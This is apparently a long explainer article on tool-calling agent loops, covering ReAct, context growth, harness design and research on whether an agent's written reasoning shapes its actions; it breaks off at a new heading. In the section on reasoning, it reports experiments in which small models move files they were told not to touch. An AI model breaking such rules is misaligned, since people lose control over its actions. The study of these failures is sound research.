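# Tool-Calling Agent Loops: How ReAct and CodeAct Work and What a Growing Context Costs

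## What happens in one turn of a tool-calling agent?

A tool-calling agent is a system in which a large language model works on a task by requesting actions and reading their results. The model can only read and write text, so ordinary software does things like opening files, searching the web and sending emails. The model writes down an action, the software carries it out, and the software returns the result to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another action. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, as do many agents that search the web or handle customer requests.

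Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. The two best-known designs are ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls, and CodeAct, in which the model writes its actions as short programs. Both normally keep the result of every action in the model's input for all later turns. When the model chooses its fiftieth action, its input includes the previous 49 results, and processing them again adds to the cost of that turn.

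### Tokens, the context window and stateless requests

A model reads and writes tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word, word fragment or punctuation mark in a fixed vocabulary. Software turns the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. Bolin (2026) explains this process for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Providers set their prices and limits in tokens. A token is usually shorter than a word. The website AI Toolbox puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words for current Claude models, or about 1.8 tokens per word.

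The context is all the text that the model reads for one request. The context window is the maximum number of tokens for one request, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a size of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent Anthropic models, and 200,000 for older ones. Instructions, tool definitions, earlier messages, tool results, images and the model's own reasoning all count toward the limit. If the input alone is too long, the request fails with an error. If the model reaches the limit while writing, its output stops there.

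The model retains nothing between requests. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes a model call as y = LM(c), where LM is the model, c the context and y the output. Training fixes the function, and nothing that happens during a run changes it. If the model looked up a train time two requests ago and the lookup is missing from c, the model has no record of it. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", and in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer by default sends the full conversation history every time.

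Both companies also offer to keep the history on their own servers. Anthropic's version is in beta, and the stored history expires five minutes after the last request. This avoids resending the old text but does not make it free. OpenAI bills all earlier input tokens as input on every new request, wherever the history is stored. Codex does not use this option. Bolin explains that resending everything keeps each request self-contained and suits customers who do not let OpenAI store their data.

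### The harness and its tools

The program that does the resending is called the harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) gives four conditions for using the term for agents. A harness must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can observe and change something outside itself; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

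According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of thirty design decisions from building one harness, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision".

The model can only request tools that it has some description of. A tool definition has a name, a statement of what the tool does, and a schema, which lists the arguments and the type of each. For a tool that looks up trains, it might look like this:

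```
{
  "name": "trains",
  "description": "Lists direct trains between two stations on one day,
                  after a given time. Returns departure times only,
                  not prices or platforms.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from":  {"type": "string", "description": "Departure station"},
      "to":    {"type": "string", "description": "Arrival station"},
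      "date":  {"type": "string", "description": "Year-month-day"},
      "after": {"type": "string", "description": "Time, 24-hour clock"}
    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "date", "after"]
  }
}
```

The model receives only the tool's definition, not the code that queries the timetable. This is why Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks a detailed description as by far the most important factor in how well a tool works, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool.

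Tool definitions reach the model as text. For example, *Getting language models to use external tools (a.k.a. function calls)*, from the manual of the Guidance programming library, explains that for OpenAI models the library rewrites the list of tools as TypeScript type definitions and puts them at the end of the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the prompt. OpenAI does something similar on its own servers and bills the definitions as input tokens. Whoever runs an agent with a hundred tools therefore pays for a hundred descriptions at every request, whether or not the agent uses them, unless the harness withholds some. As a rough guide, OpenAI advises starting with fewer than twenty tools.

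### One turn, step by step

A turn is one pass through the loop, in which the agent sends one request to the model and executes any actions in the response. Anthropic uses the word this way in the guide to its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, and Joshi calls a single pass a "step".

The harness first assembles the context. In Codex, the context starts with the system message, tool definitions and general instructions. The harness then adds the rules on what the agent may access, any instructions specific to the user or project, the current folder, and the user's message. From the second turn on, it appends the history of the run.

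The model then writes its reply, which usually contains a thought and an action. A thought is reasoning text with no effect on the outside world. It may be a visible sentence ("I'll check the weather first") or a separate block of reasoning that the provider keeps partly hidden. Codex, for instance, receives a summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning, and has to send both back with the next request. In most current systems, the action is a tool call written in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs names with values. The call contains the tool's name, its arguments, and an identifier that lets the harness match the result to the call. A reply may contain several calls.

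Next the harness parses each call and checks whether the tool exists, whether the arguments fit the schema, and whether the permission rules allow the call or require a person to approve it. It then executes the calls that pass. Anthropic's kit can run several read-only calls at the same time, but runs calls that change something one by one to avoid conflicts. When a rule blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message as the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach.

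The observation is whatever the action returns, such as a file, a list of search results, an error message, or a refusal. The harness appends it to the context after the thought and action that led to it. Observations vary widely in size, and a single large file can add thousands of tokens. Because the harness appends at the end, the old prompt remains an exact prefix of the new one, and the provider can reuse earlier computation through prompt caching. Caching lowers the price of processing the earlier tokens again, but they still take up room in the context window.

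Finally the harness tests a stop rule, and either returns control to the user or starts the next turn.

An invented example shows the context filling up. The user asks when the last train home leaves after a concert, and the agent has two tools, one for the user's diary and one for train times. This is everything the model reads at each of three turns, with the tool definitions cut down to a line:

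```
CONTEXT AT TURN 1
  instructions  Today is Monday 7 December 2026. Home station: Ilkley.
  tools         diary(date); trains(from, to, date, after)
  task          When is the last train home after Friday's concert?
```

CONTEXT AT TURN 2
  instructions  Today is Monday 7 December 2026. Home station: Ilkley.
  tools         diary(date); trains(from, to, date, after)
  task          When is the last train home after Friday's concert?
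  thought       I need the place and the finishing time of the concert.
  action        {"name": "diary", "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-11"}}
  observation   19:30-22:15 Concert, Leeds Town Hall

CONTEXT AT TURN 3
  instructions  Today is Monday 7 December 2026. Home station: Ilkley.
  tools         diary(date); trains(from, to, date, after)
  task          When is the last train home after Friday's concert?
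  thought       I need the place and the finishing time of the concert.
  action        {"name": "diary", "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-11"}}
  observation   19:30-22:15 Concert, Leeds Town Hall
  thought       It ends in Leeds at 22:15. Look for later trains.
  action        {"name": "trains", "arguments": {"from": "Leeds",
                 "to": "Ilkley", "date": "2026-12-11", "after": "22:15"}}
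  observation   22:32, 23:18
```

At turn 3 the model takes no action and answers that the last train leaves Leeds at 23:18. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations is the run's trajectory. The final context holds nine entries, but the model has read eighteen, counting repeats, because it read three at the first turn, six at the second and nine at the third. This gap widens quickly in longer runs.

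The model also chose the second call only after it had read the diary. Nobody programmed the order "diary, then trains". The loop involves a lot of rereading, but it lets the agent choose each step based on what it has found so far.

### The loop and its stop rules

In pseudocode, the whole machine takes about ten lines:

```
context = instructions + tool_definitions + task
repeat up to max_turns times:
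    reply = model(context)                     # thought and actions
    context = context + reply
    if reply has no actions: return reply      # final answer
    for each action in reply:
        if valid(action) and allowed(action): observation = execute(action)
        else: observation = error_message
        context = context + observation
    if tokens_used > budget: return "stopped: budget spent"
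return "stopped: turn limit reached"
```

Three rules can stop the loop here: a reply without actions, a turn limit and a token budget. Only the first means the model has finished. In an example from Anthropic, an agent repairs failing tests in four turns. It runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports success. A two-turn limit would have ended that run before the edit.

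Anthropic's kit can also cap a run's spending in dollars, but it can count a response's cost only after the response arrives. A run can therefore exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

The loop in a real harness can end in more ways than the pseudocode shows. A person presses Stop, the network fails, a safety filter intervenes, or the model hits its output limit mid-sentence. Several of these produce a reply with no action in it, which the fifth line above would wrongly treat as a final answer. Anthropic's interface labels each reply with a reason for stopping, which a careful harness checks. Joshi argues that every run should end with exactly one recorded reason, since otherwise a run that failed can't be distinguished from one that finished. Joshi's own harness violated this principle by storing a reply as complete when it had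 broken off without a stop reason.

The context window can also run out. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a harness with a separate phase for this. After collecting each tool result, the harness checks whether the context has passed a threshold. If it has, the harness starts compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary.

### How models learned to emit calls

The loop depends on replies that a program can parse, which early agents did not always produce. Developers described the tools in the prompt, asked for a fixed format such as a line beginning with "Search:", and had the harness find that line with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. A small deviation in wording could make the match fail. Because a language model continues text, it could also keep writing after its action and make up the result unless the harness stopped it.

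According to its guide *Function calling*, OpenAI introduced models trained for tool calling, which it used to call function calling, on 13 June 2023. These models had learned to emit a call in a set format, separate from ordinary prose, so the harness no longer had to extract it from a paragraph. Training made good calls likely but did not guarantee them. Vercel's *OpenAI Functions*, the documentation of a widely used web toolkit, warned developers at the time that the model did not always produce valid JSON and might invent parameters that were not in the schema.

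Providers closed much of that gap by constraining the output as the model produces it. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The service rules out tokens that would break the format and picks from the rest, so if the schema allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", the model can't produce any other value. OpenAI offers this as "strict mode" and recommends leaving it on. It guarantees only the format, so a call can still contain the wrong values, such as a request for trains from Leeds when the concert is in Bradford.

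Besides teaching the format, training can make a model more reliable with particular tools. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for common tools such as a command line and a text editor, and reports that Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because its training included thousands of successful runs with exactly those definitions. The company gives no figure for the difference, but an advantage is plausible, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) mentions reports that some models are trained with a particular harness in mind. Comparing two kinds of action on the same model therefore also means comparing how much training the model has had with each.

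A designer can change three parts of the loop. ReAct changes when the model reasons, CodeAct changes the form of the action, and deleting or summarizing old observations changes what stays in the context.

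## How does ReAct combine reasoning with actions?

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method in October 2022, eight months before OpenAI released its first models trained for tool calling. The name is short for "reason and act". Other researchers had already built the reasoning and acting halves separately.

The reasoning half of ReAct is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues described in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with the intermediate steps written out between question and answer, and the model then wrote similar steps for a new question. Eight such examples were enough for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model to set a record on a benchmark of school math problems. The gain disappeared when the model wrote its steps after the answer,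 so it seems to use the steps to reach the answer. But all the facts in the steps come from the model's memory, so if it gets a date wrong, nothing in the process corrects it.

WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an earlier example of the acting half of ReAct. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-3 to answer questions by operating a text-only web browser through a short list of commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. Any other text counted as an invalid action and only used up one of the allowed steps, so the model had no place to write a thought. It also began every step with a fresh context, and its only record of earlier steps was a summary of the current state. To train it, OpenAI collected about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 human comparisons of answers.

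A third system, *Inner Monologue* (2022), came closer to ReAct. It fed text about a robot's surroundings back into the prompt of the model that planned the robot's actions. Yao and colleagues call it the first closed loop of this kind, but object that its "monologue" covers only the state of the environment and what remains to be done. In ReAct, the model can write any kind of reasoning.

### A thought as a kind of action

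Yao and colleagues start from the usual description of an agent. Its context at step t consists of the observations o it has seen and the actions a it has taken. Given that context, a policy π assigns a probability to each possible action. In an agent built on a language model, the model is the policy.

```
c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)     context at step t
π(a_t | c_t),  with a_t in A                     choice of the next action
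```

ReAct enlarges the set of actions A with L, the set of all possible pieces of text:

```
Â = A ∪ L

action from A:    c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})     the environment responds
thought from L:   c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)              only the context changes
```

A thought returns no observation. *ReAct*, a blog post on the same work by Yao and Cao (2022), describes thoughts as affecting the model's internal state. More exactly, a thought changes the text the model reads next.

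The argument for why thoughts help is that getting from context to action can take several inferences, which an act-only agent has to make all at once. A thought contains nothing that the model couldn't have worked out from its context, but it lets the model make some of those inferences first and write down the result. In the example of the concert in Leeds, the model wrote that the concert "ends in Leeds at 22:15" before it looked for trains, so the next call only had to copy the station and the time.

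Since L is unlimited, an agent could hardly learn from scratch which thoughts are useful, so it needs a model that already has a good command of language. Yao and colleagues therefore left PaLM-540B unchanged and put a handful of example trajectories in the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. People wrote these examples by solving tasks and typing their thoughts alongside their actions.

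How often the model should think depends on the task. For answering questions, the examples had a thought before every action, which the paper calls dense thoughts. A household game can take fifty actions or more, most of them obvious, so its examples had sparse thoughts, placed only where they mattered, and the model decided when to write one. In the game, a thought was a command beginning with "think:", to which the environment returned "OK."

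### One question, step by step

To answer questions, the agent could take three actions on Wikipedia. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a page, or the names of five similar pages if no page matched. *Lookup* returned the next sentence containing a given string, like the find function in a browser. *Finish* gave the answer and ended the run. These tools were much weaker than the search systems of the time. Yao and colleagues chose them to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to find information by reasoning.

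One question asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The table gives a shortened version of the trajectory.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | Mountain building in and around Colorado |
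| 2 | Nothing here about an eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | So find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name can mean either of two regions |
| 4 | Try the one in the United States | search[High Plains (United States)] | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That is the range | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The plan in the first thought could not have included step 4, because nobody knew the name was ambiguous until step 3 returned.

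A person wrote this trajectory, which is one of six in the prompt that Yao and colleagues used for HotpotQA. Each question in that benchmark requires facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues found that adding more examples did not help. They made the prompts for the comparison methods by deleting parts of the same six trajectories. Deleting the thoughts gave an act-only prompt, deleting the actions and observations gave a chain-of-thought prompt, and deleting everything between question and answer gave a standard prompt. The prompts therefore differed in little besides the parts being tested.

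### Results on questions and claims

In the second benchmark, FEVER, the model has to label claims as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. In both benchmarks, the model received only the question or claim and had to remember or look up any facts it needed. The scores below are percentages from a model that is now four years old, so they are useful today only for comparing the methods with each other.

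| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then chain-of-thought majority | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Chain-of-thought majority first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

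ReAct beat act-only by about two points on both benchmarks, but on HotpotQA it scored lower than the same model answering without tools. The differences are also small compared with the noise. In an appendix, ReAct with PaLM-540B scored 29.4 on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, two points above its score in the main table, presumably because the questions differed. That shift is larger than ReAct's lead over act-only on HotpotQA.

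FEVER suited ReAct better, because a false claim may differ from a true one by a single detail. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain of thought, the model affirmed both the country and the year. The act-only agent looked the film up and still answered that the claim was supported. The ReAct agent looked it up, wrote down that the film dates from 2007, and refuted the claim. But looking things up did not always work. Asked whether Soyuz belonged to the American space program, the ReAct agent read a page on each, found that neither page mentioned the other subject, and answered that it lacked the information. The act-only agent gave the same wrong answer.

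### How the runs failed

To see why ReAct and chain of thought scored so similarly on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories, 50 with correct and 50 with incorrect answers from each method, and labelled them by hand. These are the shares among the incorrect answers:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
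| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the label | 29% | 28% |

Hallucination here means that the model made something up. For example, when asked what year an organization in the Bronx first published a scientific journal, the model with chain of thought answered 1916 instead of 1909. None of ReAct's failures were of this type. Its correct answers also rested on invented facts or reasoning less often, 6% of the time, compared with 14% for chain of thought. In one such case, ReAct looked up a district of Venice and a 2013 film to compare the release dates of two board games, and happened to pick the right game.

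ReAct made other errors that offset this. In one run, the model had to identify an actress in the musical *Hairspray* from a list of her fellow cast members, and it began searching for them one by one. In another, a search for "goddess frigg" found no page. Yao and colleagues write that an uninformative search derails the model and makes it hard to recover, and that the fixed sequence of thought, action and observation gives the model less freedom in how it reasons.

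The last row of the table accounts for more than a quarter of the failures of both methods. In one case, a model answered "Psych" to a question about a television series and was marked wrong because the expected answer was a whole sentence about *Psych*. Excluding these cases and multiplying the remaining shares by each method's overall failure rate gives about 51 real errors per hundred questions for both methods. This is a rough estimate from small samples, but it fits the scores. On HotpotQA, access to Wikipedia replaced one type of error with others and left the overall error rate about the same.

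Since ReAct and chain of thought failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them. In one version, the agent started with ReAct and fell back on a majority vote among chain-of-thought answers if it had not finished within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The other version started with the vote and switched to ReAct if no answer won at least half the samples, which suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. The first version did best on HotpotQA and the second on FEVER. On HotpotQA, much of the improvement came from the vote, which raised chain of thought's score from 29.4 to 33.4, and adding ReAct raised it to 35.1. ReAct contributed more on FEVER, where adding it to the vote raised the score from 60.4 to 64.6. The combinations needed only three to five samples to match the vote alone with 21.

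### Repetition loops

Yao and colleagues found a frequent reasoning error in ReAct, not seen with chain of thought, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop. They suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. They suggested that a search over several possible continuations might help, but did not test this.

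A run from ALFWorld, the household game, shows such a loop, although it comes from the act-only agent. The agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. It picked up a knife and tried to clean it in the sink without first walking there, and the game returned "Nothing happens." It then looked for another knife, failed to pick it up, went back for the first one, which it was already holding, and tried again to clean it from the wrong place. After that, it repeated the same six commands until the run ended. Each failure added a line to the context but no hint about what to do differently. An agent in this state stops only when it reaches a turn limit or uses up its budget.

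ReAct solved the same game. After taking the knife, the model wrote that it now had to go to the sink and clean it, and did so.

### Long games and shopping

Thoughts made a much larger difference in ALFWorld than in question answering. An ALFWorld game can have more than fifty locations and take an expert more than fifty steps. Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories for each of six task types and combined different ordered pairs of them into six prompts per type. ReAct succeeded in 57% of 134 unseen games on average and 71% with its best prompts. The best act-only prompts succeeded in 45%, below even the worst ReAct result of 48%.

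ReAct also beat BUTLER, which reached 37% after learning from about 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type. The comparison is limited evidence for ReAct because PaLM-540B started with far more general knowledge, such as where knives are usually kept. Another team had fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3,553 games and done much better than BUTLER, but Yao and colleagues left that system out of the comparison because it had trained on all the task types together.

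The ReAct paper also reports a test of a variant whose thoughts were limited to the goal and the current subgoal, in the style of *Inner Monologue*. The best success rate fell from 71% to 53%. In a game that required putting a clean knife on a countertop, this version of the agent wrote that it needed to "find a clean knife", but it picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop, and then repeatedly tried to put it there again. These results suggest that the content of the thoughts causes ReAct's gains, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks.

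The last benchmark was WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a description. With one example in the prompt, ReAct bought a fully matching product in 40.0% of 500 tasks, and act-only did so in 30.1%. A system trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions reached 29.1%, and further reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 instructions did not improve that result. Human experts reached 59.6%.

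In one task, the agent had to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50. The act-only agent clicked the first result, strawberry banana crisps at $85, and bought it. The ReAct agent wrote why the first two results did not fit and opened the third. In its next thought it settled on the pack of six, but it then correctly selected the pack of sixteen. So a written thought does not always reflect what determines the next action.

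Yao and colleagues also tried editing the agent's thoughts by hand. In an ALFWorld run that had failed because of a hallucinated thought, a person removed the false sentence and added hints to a later thought, and the agent then completed the task. The person made two edits instead of typing dozens of commands.

### Training a model to use the pattern

All these results came from prompting a very large model. On HotpotQA with smaller versions of PaLM, of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples in the prompt. IBM also stresses in its explainer that ReAct agents depend heavily on the ability of the central model.

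Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a specific task, reversed the order. Writing thousands of trajectories by hand was too much work, so Yao and colleagues had the large model generate them with ReAct and kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer. They did the same for the other methods. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four methods at both model sizes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one.

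Standard and chain-of-thought training did much worse than ReAct and act-only training. According to Yao and colleagues, the first two teach a model to memorize facts, some of them possibly invented, while the other two teach it to look facts up, which carries over to new questions. They ran this test on only one benchmark, but it anticipated the training on successful runs that Anthropic now uses for its own tools.

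### ReAct in 2026

The software vendor Respan says that in 2022 ReAct meant a prompt with text labels for thoughts, actions and observations, and that it now means a chat loop with structured tool calls and reasoning inside the model. According to FutureAGI's *What Is the ReAct Pattern?*, the default loops of LangChain, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits and several other frameworks follow this pattern. Research papers also use the term broadly, including *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), on malicious AI models, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on 3D printing. Researchers who propose cheaper designs commonly compare them with ReAct as the baseline.

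Respan argues that every tool-calling agent in production does exactly what ReAct described, which is true of the loop but not of the thoughts. A model may now make several calls with no visible reasoning in between, which is closer to the sparse thoughts in ReAct's household game than to the dense ones in its question-answering prompts. When the provider hides or encrypts the reasoning, as OpenAI does for Codex, a person can't repair a run by editing a thought the way Yao and colleagues did.

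## Do the written thoughts improve what the agent does?

ReAct's largest gains over act-only prompts came in ALFWorld, a household game. Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati doubted that the thoughts caused those gains. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (May 2024), they kept the game and its tasks and rewrote only the solved examples in the prompt. They argued that if the reasoning in those examples matters, moving it or emptying it of content should lower the success rate.

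### Rewriting the thoughts

In one version of the prompt, Verma and colleagues combined all the thoughts in each of the two solved games into a single plan before the first command. The plan left out details the agent could not know yet, such as which cabinet holds the bottle. In another version, they replaced every thought with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task. They also reversed the order of the steps inside each thought. A further version included two failed commands, each with the game's reply "Nothing happens.", and no advice on what to do next.

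The table gives success rates in percent, from 134 games for the two GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the others.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Steps inside thoughts reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
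| Failed commands, no advice | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all three OpenAI models, by 17 to 20 points. A plan at the start is still a thought, so this result is evidence against alternating thoughts with actions, not against thinking. It makes sense for this game because most tasks follow a recipe (find the object, take it, clean it, put it somewhere) that a model can write down before seeing anything.

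The placebo is the harder test, and its results differ between models. Each score comes from only sixty games, so a difference of less than roughly 17 points could plausibly be due to chance. GPT-4's 13-point gain with the placebo is below that threshold. Claude 3 Opus, which had the best original score, lost 27 points, or almost half its successes. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. Their table supports that conclusion for the OpenAI models but contradicts it for Opus.

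The scores may also reflect something other than reasoning, because the game partly measures whether a model can copy the command format. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed a thought with an invalid command 80% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku never produced a valid command, so the researchers left it out. GPT-4 did worse than both GPT-3.5 models.

### Examples from another task

The last row of the table is the main evidence for the paper's own explanation, that the model imitates examples that closely resemble the task. Success collapsed for all four models when both examples came from a different task type. With one example from the right task type and one from the wrong type, Opus still reached 60.0%, but GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 44.7% to 17.9%. Replacing 36 names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to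 1.6% but hardly changed GPT-3.5 Instruct's.

Some of the collapse has a simpler explanation. For heating tasks, both substitute examples came from tasks that only involve putting an object somewhere, so they never showed the command for heating. But a missing command can't explain another test, in which GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of putting away one object and had to put away two. The task needed no new command, and the success rate still fell from 52% to 9%. The dependence on examples isn't limited to ReAct. When GPT-3.5 Turbo used the version with all thoughts at the start, two examples from another task type cut its score from 46.6% to 10.4%.

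Every version in the study changes the examples, which limits how far its results apply to current agents. A current agent typically receives instructions and tool definitions but no solved examples. It learns to think before acting during training, so rewriting examples cannot test that habit.

### Reasoning between tool calls

Laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Some of these models reason only once, before their first tool call, while others also reason after each result, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows both approaches on the task of calculating the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and comparing it with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model plans both steps, calls a calculator, queries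 a database and answers. With interleaving, it also writes a thought after each tool result. Both versions find that the revenue of $7,500 is 44% above the average, so the extra thoughts did not improve the answer in this example.

Before its models did this routinely, Anthropic tested a "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tool only gives the model a place to write, much like the "think:" command in ReAct's household game. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, success rose from 37.0% to 57.0% on the airline part and from 78.3% to 81.2% on the retail part, where the policy is simpler. On SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, the gain averaged 1.6%. On the airline part, the tool helped much less without a prompt giving examples of how to reason about customers' requests, which fits what Verma and colleagues found about the value of well-matched examples.

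*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) found no consistent improvement when agents were required to call a think tool before every step in three customer-service settings, including both from τ-bench.

### Does the model act on what it wrote?

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, in effect ran the placebo test on a modern model. Their agent had to archive log files without touching any that were locked. A background job kept locking and unlocking files, and it reported which file it had changed but not whether that file was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history in its context. When Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered directly, it broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned first, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%.

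They then froze 400 moments from recorded runs and changed the text just before the command. With no reasoning, 49% of the attempts broke the rule. A row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning made almost no difference, at 47%. Reasoning the model had written for a different run raised the rate to 82%, while its reasoning for the same run lowered it to 6%. An accurate table of which files were locked lowered the rate only from 49% to 32%. The model apparently needs both the facts and the steps that lead from them to a permitted command.

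The most direct evidence comes from swapping the agent's reasoning. The researchers built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, the agent never moved the locked file. With the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. The reasoning therefore steered the action even when it contradicted the history, so a wrong thought can lead directly to a wrong action. However, for Qwen3.5-9B, the swap changed little when the file's lock had switched during the run. The experiment also used small models in a very small environment.

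### Keeping or dropping earlier thoughts

A thought that stays in the context, like an observation, uses tokens again at every later turn. The main providers keep an agent's thoughts there while it works on one request. Anthropic's *Thinking* requires the harness to send thinking blocks back complete and unmodified with each tool result, and OpenAI also tells developers to return the reasoning with the tool's output.

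When the user sends a new message, Claude models before Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 lose their earlier reasoning, while later Opus and Sonnet models keep all of it. OpenAI's models dropped it by default until GPT-5.6, which keeps it. For OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises keeping the reasoning until the model gives a final answer. Some harnesses lose the reasoning by accident. MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory quoted by Willison (2025), complained that the widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to pass it back.

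A harness can also lose thoughts by editing what came before them. If it rewrites an old tool result, OpenAI's service removes the reasoning after that result on GPT-6.2 and later models, and Anthropic's service may reject the whole request on Claude Fable 5.2.

The laboratories' own measurements favor keeping thoughts:

- OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) gives a gain of about 3% on SWE-bench.
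- In OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, the score on τ-bench's retail tasks rises from 73.9% to 78.2% when the harness switches to an interface that passes reasoning back.
- *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes consistent gains, largest in software engineering and long web searches.

Other researchers got more mixed results. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping the earlier reasoning added 2 to 5% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool calls. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) restarted runs from the same point with and without the earlier reasoning. On HotpotQA, four models scored 9 to 23 points lower without it. On ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, four Qwen3 models did about as well either way, while gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and 3 with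 it. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping the reasoning lowered the average result in three of four kinds of goal-directed dialogue.

Wisznia and colleagues give examples of each policy wasting work. An agent that no longer sees its plan writes it out again, and an agent that does see it may repeat it. The rewriting is one reason dropping thoughts doesn't reliably save money. With full caching, dropping them made the ScienceWorld runs of three Qwen3 models 1.7 to 1.9 times as expensive.

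Old thoughts can also become wrong. In the file-locking task, Mouseli and Moayedi had the background job lock a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. When Qwen3-8B answered without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes in the context and in 10 without them. An agent that reasoned at every turn gained almost nothing from keeping its old thoughts over eight turns. Over sixteen turns, keeping them cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%, so it seems to matter more as the history grows.

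### Training a model to skip thoughts

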